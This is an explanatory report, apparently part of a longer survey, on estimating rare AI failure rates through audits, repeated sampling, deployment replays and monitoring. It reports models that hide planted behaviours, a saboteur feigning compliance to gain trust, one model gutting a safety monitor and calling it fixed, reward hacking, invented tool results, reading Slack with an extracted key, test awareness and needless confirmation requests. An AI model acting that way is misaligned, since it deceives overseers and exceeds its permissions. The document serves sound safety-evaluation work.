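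These tools are now part of routine safety testing. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. With the third version, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the results more independent.

### How often audits miss planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary model has, so researchers plant flaws in models and count how many an audit finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which made 56 models.

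An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right:

| Tools or models | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools on the hardest group of models | 22.2% |

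The best tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. In the hardest group, the models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and further training had penalised them for admitting it. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group.

Repeating an audit helps less than the averages suggest because the misses are concentrated in certain behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users who were wrong in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the tendency to agree in 41. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and many pursued ideas from the summaries. Petri's default scenarios also focused on behaviours such as sabotage, which had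 little to do with most of the planted ones.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence and misread it. Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm directly, but agents took it for flattery.

A stronger investigator might find more, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared. But the task was easier than a real audit because the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and several of the behaviours showed up in many ordinary answers. A failure that occurs once in a million decisions would be much harder to find. People have done better in at least one such exercise. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

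In a test of Anthropic's own release audits, human review also caught saboteurs that the automated results missed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from about 700 seed instructions. The automated report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly, mostly by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

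The evidence against the other two saboteurs was in the transcripts, and the judge had usually flagged it. But the tool averaged scores over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, and this hid the evidence. For rare failures, the highest scores therefore matter more than the average. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so the test provides little evidence about models that conceal their aims.

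### Many answers to the same prompt

Once testers have a set of risky prompts, they can measure how often each one causes a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes a method, APST, based on stress tests of electronics, which use heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. In APST, testers send the same prompts to a model many times, sometimes with more randomness in the model's answers.

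Broadwater took 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. With three answers per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

Repeated sampling can reveal prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that elicits a failure 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three trials, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. Repeated sampling can't explain most of the drop in scores here, though, because extra answers make an average more precise without lowering it. The benchmark also gives half a mark to some answers that APST counts as failures, but scoring each model's 9,000 answers the benchmark's way still gives only about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the original scores. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps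 the judging.

The definition of failure also changes the result. Broadwater projected the number of failures per 100,000 queries under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse clearly | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| All of these and incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

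Gemma often failed to refuse clearly, while GPT-OSS more often produced gibberish. A company worried about dangerous instructions would use the first row, and one running a customer helpline might use the last. The second definition is strict, since even a harmless reply to a harmful request counts as a failure unless it explicitly refuses.

These projections don't apply to ordinary traffic, because they assume 100,000 queries like the 90 prompts. If one real request in 1,000 resembled the prompts and the rest caused no failures, Gemma's projected failures would fall from 19,504 to about 20.

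### What a search without failures means

If 3,000 random trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. The rule doesn't apply to 3,000 failed attacks from a directed search, because nobody knows what share of real inputs those attacks represent.

A search that finds no failures can lower the probability that a flaw exists, if the search method has a known record of finding such flaws. Suppose a tester believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of flaw, and an audit would detect it 58% of the time. If the audit never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the probability falls to 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to 8.0%. Both detection rates are success rates from AuditBench, and they may not apply to natural flaws or to audits where the investigator doesn't know that a flaw is present. The resulting probabilities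 describe only whether the flaw exists, not how often it would cause a failure.

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of possible failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of its six threat categories a search reaches. A search could reach all six and still miss a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

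The Good–Turing method, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies to machine learning, uses a random sample to estimate what share of future cases will be of unseen kinds. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the size of the sample. If 30 kinds of failure appear once each in a random sample of 1,000 failures, about 3% of future failures should be of kinds not yet seen. But a directed search isn't random, because it returns to whatever has worked before. If nearly all its questions are about being invisible, few new kinds will appear, and the estimate will be far too low.

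### Realism and recognition

A red-team failure may depend on a situation that would never arise in use. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only among starting conditions that the simulator could produce at random. An auditor model is not limited in this way and may generate implausible emails or tools that behave inconsistently.

The audits' lack of realism doesn't seem to have caused at least one kind of failure, cheating on coding tasks. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average score on their measure of how hard the audits were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Other failures may depend more on an artificial setting.

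Unrealistic scenarios can also hide failures, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs considered whether a request to release a model without permission was a test. It then refused, and only its written reasoning showed that it had concluded that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to carry out sabotage later.

Petri 2.0 added more realistic seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Claude models then stated less often that they were being tested. But the changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour could mean that the model did not notice the opportunity. Dish, an add-on from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, runs the audit inside the software that surrounds the model in real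 use, with its actual system prompt and tools. This removes many clues that the situation is artificial, though the auditor still invents the user's requests.

### When existence matters more than frequency

For the most severe harms, finding one failure can justify action. An attacker who finds a prompt that draws out instructions for a weapon can reuse and share it, so its rarity in past traffic offers little protection. The same applies to some failures without an attacker. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of Treutlein and colleagues' models emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. A developer wouldn't need to know how often this happens before delaying a release. In its account of the first version of Petri, Anthropic likewise says that individual findings deserve investigation whatever the average scores.

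This argument is convincing for deciding whether to investigate or block a release, but it doesn't help much in choosing between models, because a long enough search will find some failure in almost any of them. Even the safest model that Angell and colleagues tested gave some harmful answers once they had sampled enough. A developer with dozens of known failures also has to consider both severity and frequency when deciding which to fix first.

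Fixing the failures found by a search may also leave others in place. Uesato and colleagues reran the situations in which their agents had failed during training. One humanoid agent no longer failed in any of them, but it still fell in other situations.

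## Replaying real conversations before a release

A developer that has already released an older model can estimate how often a failure will occur when people use a new one. It gives the new model past conversations with the older model and counts the failures in the new model's answers. Red-teaming can't provide this estimate. OpenAI calls the method *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the method's forecasts for several ChatGPT models with the failure rates after release.

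### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
3. Let the unreleased model write the next answer.
4. Run an automated audit that searches the answers for new kinds of failure, and add any it finds to the list of known ones.
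5. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of failure and count the answers it flags. The share of flagged answers is the forecast.
6. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a travel itinerary and then asked what the trip would cost. The replay keeps the old model's itinerary, and the new model answers the question about cost. The replay stops there, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

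The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, 11 involved forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with self-harm. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, coding agents, other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't describe those uses.

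The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test, because the researchers made them without knowing the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

### Predicting rises and falls

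A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, which had led earlier models to misbehave. If the new model failed on more of these prompts than the old one, they took this as a prediction that the failure would become more common in use. The hard prompts covered nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases:

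| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Hard prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation's advantage was therefore limited to large changes. Three of the six large changes that the hard prompts missed involved extremist content. None of the models failed on those prompts, so the scores couldn't change. Without that category, the simulation would have been right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 release. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the hard prompts predicted two. For large changes across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

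### Predicting the rates themselves

The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 answers would be either 15 or 6.7. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 were much better than this and some much worse:

| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
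|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's clearest success was predicting almost exactly the threefold rise in false claims about tools. But the nine largest errors among the 20 forecasts were all underestimates, so the simulation tended to make the model look safer than it was. Multiplying every forecast by a safety factor would help, but covering calculator hacking would require a factor of 21, which would make most of the other forecasts useless.

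The same judge measured both the forecast and the real rate, so its errors can make the forecast seem more accurate than it is. If a judge wrongly flags ten harmless answers in every 100,000, a real tripling from 2 failures to 6 will look like an increase of only a third, from 12 to 16.

### The guess that nothing will change

It takes much less work to forecast that each failure will be as common with the new model as with the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast on average, but it didn't.

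They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. If p is the forecast and θ the observed rate, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is roughly

θ ln(θ/p) − θ + p

This score gives much more weight to common failures. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremist content and 2.5 for invented facts, but the error on invented facts counted about 40 times as much. The simulation scored better than the guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Without invented facts, its average would have been better. An earlier version of the analysis slightly favoured the simulation, but only because a transcription error put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000.

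The simulation was more accurate than a guess of no change mainly where rates changed a lot. Measured by the ratio of forecast to real rate, it was closer than the guess for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the guess, which is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold for those 11. A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change. Still, the main reason to make a forecast is to catch large changes, and a guess of no change always misses them.

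Predicting rates from the hard prompts is more difficult, because it requires converting the failure rate on those prompts into a rate in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues converted it with a line fitted to the three earlier models. The simulation scored better on average (p = 0.047) and for six of the nine kinds of forbidden content. They don't treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the results.

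### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour beforehand. They know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so their evidence that the audit can find unknown failures rests on a single, fairly common failure.

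For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would be about a sixth as common as with GPT-5.2, but it was three times as common. In a billion answers, the real rate would produce 352,000 cases and the forecast rate 17,000. Chance can't explain the difference, because if the simulation replayed each of the roughly 200,000 sampled GPT-5.2 conversations once, the real rate would have produced about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to about three.

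Either users had different conversations with the new model, or the simulation ran the model differently from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Both the model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. The total error is a product of two factors:

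real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / replay of old conversations)

The first factor measures the effect of the environment, and the second measures the effect of the change in conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

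The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real product. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on websites and files that change. Either problem could plausibly affect calculator hacking, which requires a working browser tool.

In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI repeated the check on GPT-5.5. The median error from the environment alone was still 1.5-fold. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but after the miss with GPT-5.4, this result is hard to trust without a check against real use. Changes to the simulation had also prevented a fair check of the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

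The choice of conversations can still affect the results. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations. They also caution that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model that suddenly gained new abilities or tools, since users might then ask for things that no old conversation contains.

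### How rare a failure can be before the method misses it

Before checking GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of failure, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a failure would have to be for them to find it. They assumed their audit would catch any failure that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds of failure, or 0.5% for each kind. A failure expected to occur 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Twenty occurrences in about 700,000 conversations is a rate of 2.86 in 100,000.

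The audit found nothing new. But a failure just below that threshold would occur about 28,600 times in a billion answers, and ten such failures would total 286,000. The threshold applies to a check after release, with a larger sample than the earlier models provided. By the same rule, a simulation with 200,000 conversations could miss new failures as common as 10 in 100,000, or 100,000 in a billion answers. These figures assume that the audit catches every failure with ten examples in the sample, which seems optimistic given how often the audits in AuditBench missed planted flaws.

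Known failures are easier to count because a judge checks every answer for them. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would mean 5,000 failures in a billion. If a sample of 200,000 answers contained no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 200,000, or 15,000 in a billion.

A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures, and the extreme-value forecasts of Jones and colleagues are another way to extrapolate to failure rates too low for the simulation to measure. Neither method helps if the new model fails only in situations that never arose with the old one.

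### Whether the model can recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is being tested, in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation looked like a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how others would grade or oversee its work.

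| Source of the conversations | Looks like a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Replays are hard to recognise because everything before the final answer comes from a real conversation. Ordinary tests have obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The 5% for real use is how often the separate copy, when asked directly, said a real conversation was a test. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 suspected a test in one conversation in 20. The copy's false alarms mostly came from schoolwork and from users trying out the model for themselves.

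Evaluation awareness was slightly rarer in the replays than in real use. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that replays without simulated tools may contain fewer broken tools and unexpected file changes, which can make a model suspect a test. If so, the rate was lower partly because the replays were less realistic.

### Simulated tools for agents

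Agents are harder to replay because a task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the files and services the agent used may have changed since the original conversation. A developer also can't safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets.

Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, this time with GPT-5.5, and used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Where possible, it ran commands on the copied code and returned the real results.

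To test the simulation, the researchers showed a judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of test over eight rounds, and OpenAI got about 42% in similar tests with two later models. A convincing replay could also produce the wrong failure rates. OpenAI found that replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 gave misalignment rates close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence about the accuracy of those rates.

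OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on internal coding work. The simulation predicted that the new model would more often take severe actions, meaning ones that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of employees' actual use showed an increase of similar size.

The replay for the next model forecast fewer severe actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that across 54,218 replayed internal tasks, Astra took 34 severe actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 73. That is 53% fewer, though with so few cases the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI's monitor flagged no action by either model as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the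 rule of three, this rules out only rates above about one in 18,000 tasks.

The models also showed more evaluation awareness in these replays, voicing suspicion that they were being tested in the reasoning for 9.6% of Astra's tasks and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Those conversations came from several models, so the difference doesn't prove that Astra noticed the simulation. Astra may also mention tests more often in real work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe actions. That is reassuring, but the model may have had suspicions it didn't write down. According to the same system card, Astra's misbehaviour is also less visible in its reasoning than that of earlier models was in theirs.

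### Replays with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test forecasts. These conversations took place in 2023 and 2024, with much older models. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent conversations. Predictions from the WildChat replays about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure were right 63.9% of the time.

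Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The replays reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, though the conversations took place long before that model existed. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

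WildChat was much less useful for failures that mostly affect agents. On the six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as on the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A judge can detect a false claim from the answer alone, but it may need the reasoning to detect uncertainty that the answer leaves out.

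Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any answer it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking as GPT-5.4, but both judges are from OpenAI and may favour its models.

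The agreement is surprising because Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, while most WildChat prompts are ordinary. Models that do well on everyday requests may also be safer in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less encouraging explanation, that both rankings depend mostly on common faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. This must be true of the WildChat ranking, at least, because 10,000 prompts are too few to reveal rare faults.

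## Monitoring systems in use

After a release, a developer can observe real use instead of simulating it. A system that makes ten million decisions a day will produce a one-in-ten-million failure about once a day, but that failure is hard to recognise among the decisions that went well.

Providers can look for rare failures by having people read a random sample of decisions, using automated checks called *monitors* to flag suspect ones, collecting reports from users, and releasing a new version to a small share of users first. The examples below use a system that makes ten million decisions a day and fails on one in 100,000, or 100 times a day.

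### Reading a random sample

Random review gives an unbiased failure rate because every decision is equally likely to be picked. It can also reveal kinds of failure nobody thought to look for, but it is slow to find rare ones. If a system makes 10 million decisions a day and fails once in 100,000, reviewers who read 1,000 decisions a day will see a failure about once every 100 days. They need 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then the system will have failed about 30,000 times. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, three days are enough.

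The average number of failures that happen before a reviewer sees one depends only on the share of decisions that reviewers read. Here they read one in 10,000, so the first failure they see is, on average, the 10,000th. For it to be the 100th, they would have to read one decision in 100, or 100,000 a day.

### False alarms

A monitor can check every decision, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose it catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless decisions. In a million decisions, it will produce these alarms:

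| | Decisions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless decisions | 999,990 | 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. The monitor catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags only one harmless decision in 1,000, but there are 100,000 harmless decisions for every failure, so it raises about 100 false alarms per failure.

Raising the monitor's detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless decision in 100,000. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its work on mental health conversations, where it accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

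At ten million decisions a day, the monitor raises about 10,100 alarms. If each takes five minutes to check, that is a day's work for 105 people. Reviewers still find far more failures this way than by checking decisions at random. They find about ten real failures in every thousand alarms, whereas they would have to check 100,000 random decisions, on average, to find one.

False alarms are more disruptive when a monitor blocks actions than when it flags them for later review. A monitor that wrongly blocks 0.1% of an agent's steps will interrupt about 5% of the 50-step tasks in which the agent does nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses the two approaches separately in its account of how the company monitors its own use of its models. More false alarms are acceptable when actions are checked afterward, but such checks can't prevent the first failure, so it makes sense to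 reserve blocking for actions that would be hard to reverse.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A provider can reduce false alarms by having a slower, more capable model check the first monitor's alarms. Suppose the second model keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. Of the 1,010 alarms per million decisions, about 9 real ones and 10 false ones remain. People then read about 194 alarms a day instead of 10,100. The second model also runs on only about one decision in 1,000, so the provider can spend far more on each check.

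The second model may dismiss fewer than 99% of the false alarms, because the harmless decisions it checks are the ones suspicious enough for the first model to have flagged. If it dismisses 80%, about 200 false alarms remain per million decisions, and only one alarm in 22 is real. The second model also cannot catch failures that the first one missed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of conversations with its Claude models, used this kind of two-stage check. It started with 1,499,397 conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those that seemed irrelevant and passed the remaining 110,233 (7.35%) to the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

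The researchers checked what the filter missed by running both models on 5,000 other conversations, on which users had given feedback. The filter removed 78.4% of them, including about 12% of those in which the larger model found a moderate or severe problem. The true share of problems missed could be higher, because this check doesn't count those that both models missed.

### User reports

Users can report harm that happens after a conversation ends, which monitoring the conversation can't detect. If we assume they report one failure in 1,000, the provider will receive a report about every ten days and has a 95% chance of receiving at least one within 30 days. The provider can't calculate a failure rate from the number of reports without knowing what share of failures users actually report.

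People also can't report failures they don't notice. For example, a model that engages in calculator hacking may still give the right answer, so the user has no reason to complain.

Some failures please users. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed kept believing them. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that a model has become more flattering.

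Trends in feedback are also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe problems appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different users had started giving feedback.

### Staged release and rollback

A provider can first send 1% of traffic to a new version and return those users to the old version (a *rollback*) if something goes wrong. In the example, the new version makes 100,000 decisions a day and fails once a day. The monitor raises only about 100 alarms a day, so people can read them all, and the provider has a 95% chance of finding a failure within about three days.

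Showing that the new version is worse than the old one takes longer. If the new version fails twice as often, the provider needs about nine days for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there. For failures that are ten times rarer, the provider needs about 90 days.

A staged release mainly reduces the number of failures that happen while the provider investigates. If the provider takes two days to confirm a problem and withdraw the new version, that version will fail another 200 times if it receives all the traffic, but only about twice if it receives 1%.

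A rollback can't recover leaked passwords or undo every action an agent has taken. A short trial may also miss failures with a shared cause. If the trigger occurs on one day in 100, a nine-day trial has only a 9% chance of including it. Running the trial for more days would raise that chance, but adding users would not.

This table gives the time each method needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure:

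| Method | Failure rate of 1 in 100,000 | Failure rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 random decisions a day | 300 days | 8 years |
| User reports, if users report one failure in 1,000 | 30 days | 300 days |
| Reading 1,000 of the first monitor's alarms a day | 7 hours | 3 days |
| Reading every alarm during a release to 1% of traffic | 3 days | 30 days |

The last two rows assume that the monitor catches 99% of failures. But it may miss every failure of a kind it wasn't designed to detect, and random review and user reports may then be the only methods that work.

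### Correcting a measured rate

Providers also use automated judges to measure how often a model fails. If a provider counted every alarm in the example as a failure, it would report 1,010 failures per million decisions, about 100 times the true rate.

A standard correction exists for cases where the judge's error rates are known. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, f the share of harmless decisions that it wrongly flags, and q the share of all decisions that it flags. Then:

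q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for AI failures. The correction works well when failures are fairly common. If a judge flags 3% of answers, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the corrected failure rate is 2.2%. If the judge actually wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless answers, the corrected rate only falls to 2.1%.

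For rare failures, a similar error in f ruins the estimate. The monitor in the example flags 1,010 decisions per million, and the correction gives very different results depending on its assumed false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failures per million decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 111 |
| 0.10% (the true value) | 10 |
| 0.11% | −91 |

To estimate the false-alarm rate, people must label some decisions by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate the remaining uncertainty in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers leave a range of ten percentage points. That may be precise enough for a benchmark score, but it is far too wide to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000.

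By the same method, people would have to label ten million harmless decisions to reduce the uncertainty to the size of the failure rate. Labeling that many random decisions instead would make the judge unnecessary, because the sample would contain about 100 failures, enough to measure the rate directly to within 10%.

Reviewers can reach the same precision by reading a thousandth as many decisions if they check only the alarms, because about 10,000 alarms contain roughly 100 real failures. They count the real failures and divide by 0.99 to allow for the ones the monitor missed. The resulting estimate does not depend on the false-alarm rate.

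Reviewers still need to verify the 99% catch rate. The monitor in the example misses only one failure per ten million decisions, so they would almost never find one by reading decisions it had passed. They can test it on past or planted failures instead, but new failures may look different. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the related point that one set of labels can correct the rates of several models only if the judge makes the same share of mistakes on each. The judge might make more mistakes on a new model, for example, if that model invents facts more convincingly than the old one.

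### Published rates of users in distress

Some published rates, including most of OpenAI's October 2025 figures, measure signs of distress in users rather than failures of the model. As noted in the first section, 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The Decoder calculated that this share of users amounts to 1.2 million people a week. The three groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added together.

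The user total comes from Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, which notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently given a figure of 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of users or messages it analysed, or the error rates of its classifiers. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% could account for all the messages counted as signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low rates, and that its estimates may change materially.

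A person in crisis may receive a good answer, so none of these figures is a failure rate. OpenAI reported only relative changes in how often the model failed in everyday use. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in real traffic by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It also reported a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. In OpenAI's tests, 91% to 97% of the updated model's answers met the company's standards, but the test conversations were deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary traffic.

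The failure rate per message is the share of messages that show distress multiplied by the share of those that the model answers badly. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages but did not publish how many of these the model answered badly. If the share were 2%, for example, the model would fail once in 100,000 messages overall.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad answer. When clinicians rated the same responses, they agreed only 71–77% of the time. This limits how accurately anyone can measure a judge's errors, because the correction above assumes the human labels are right.

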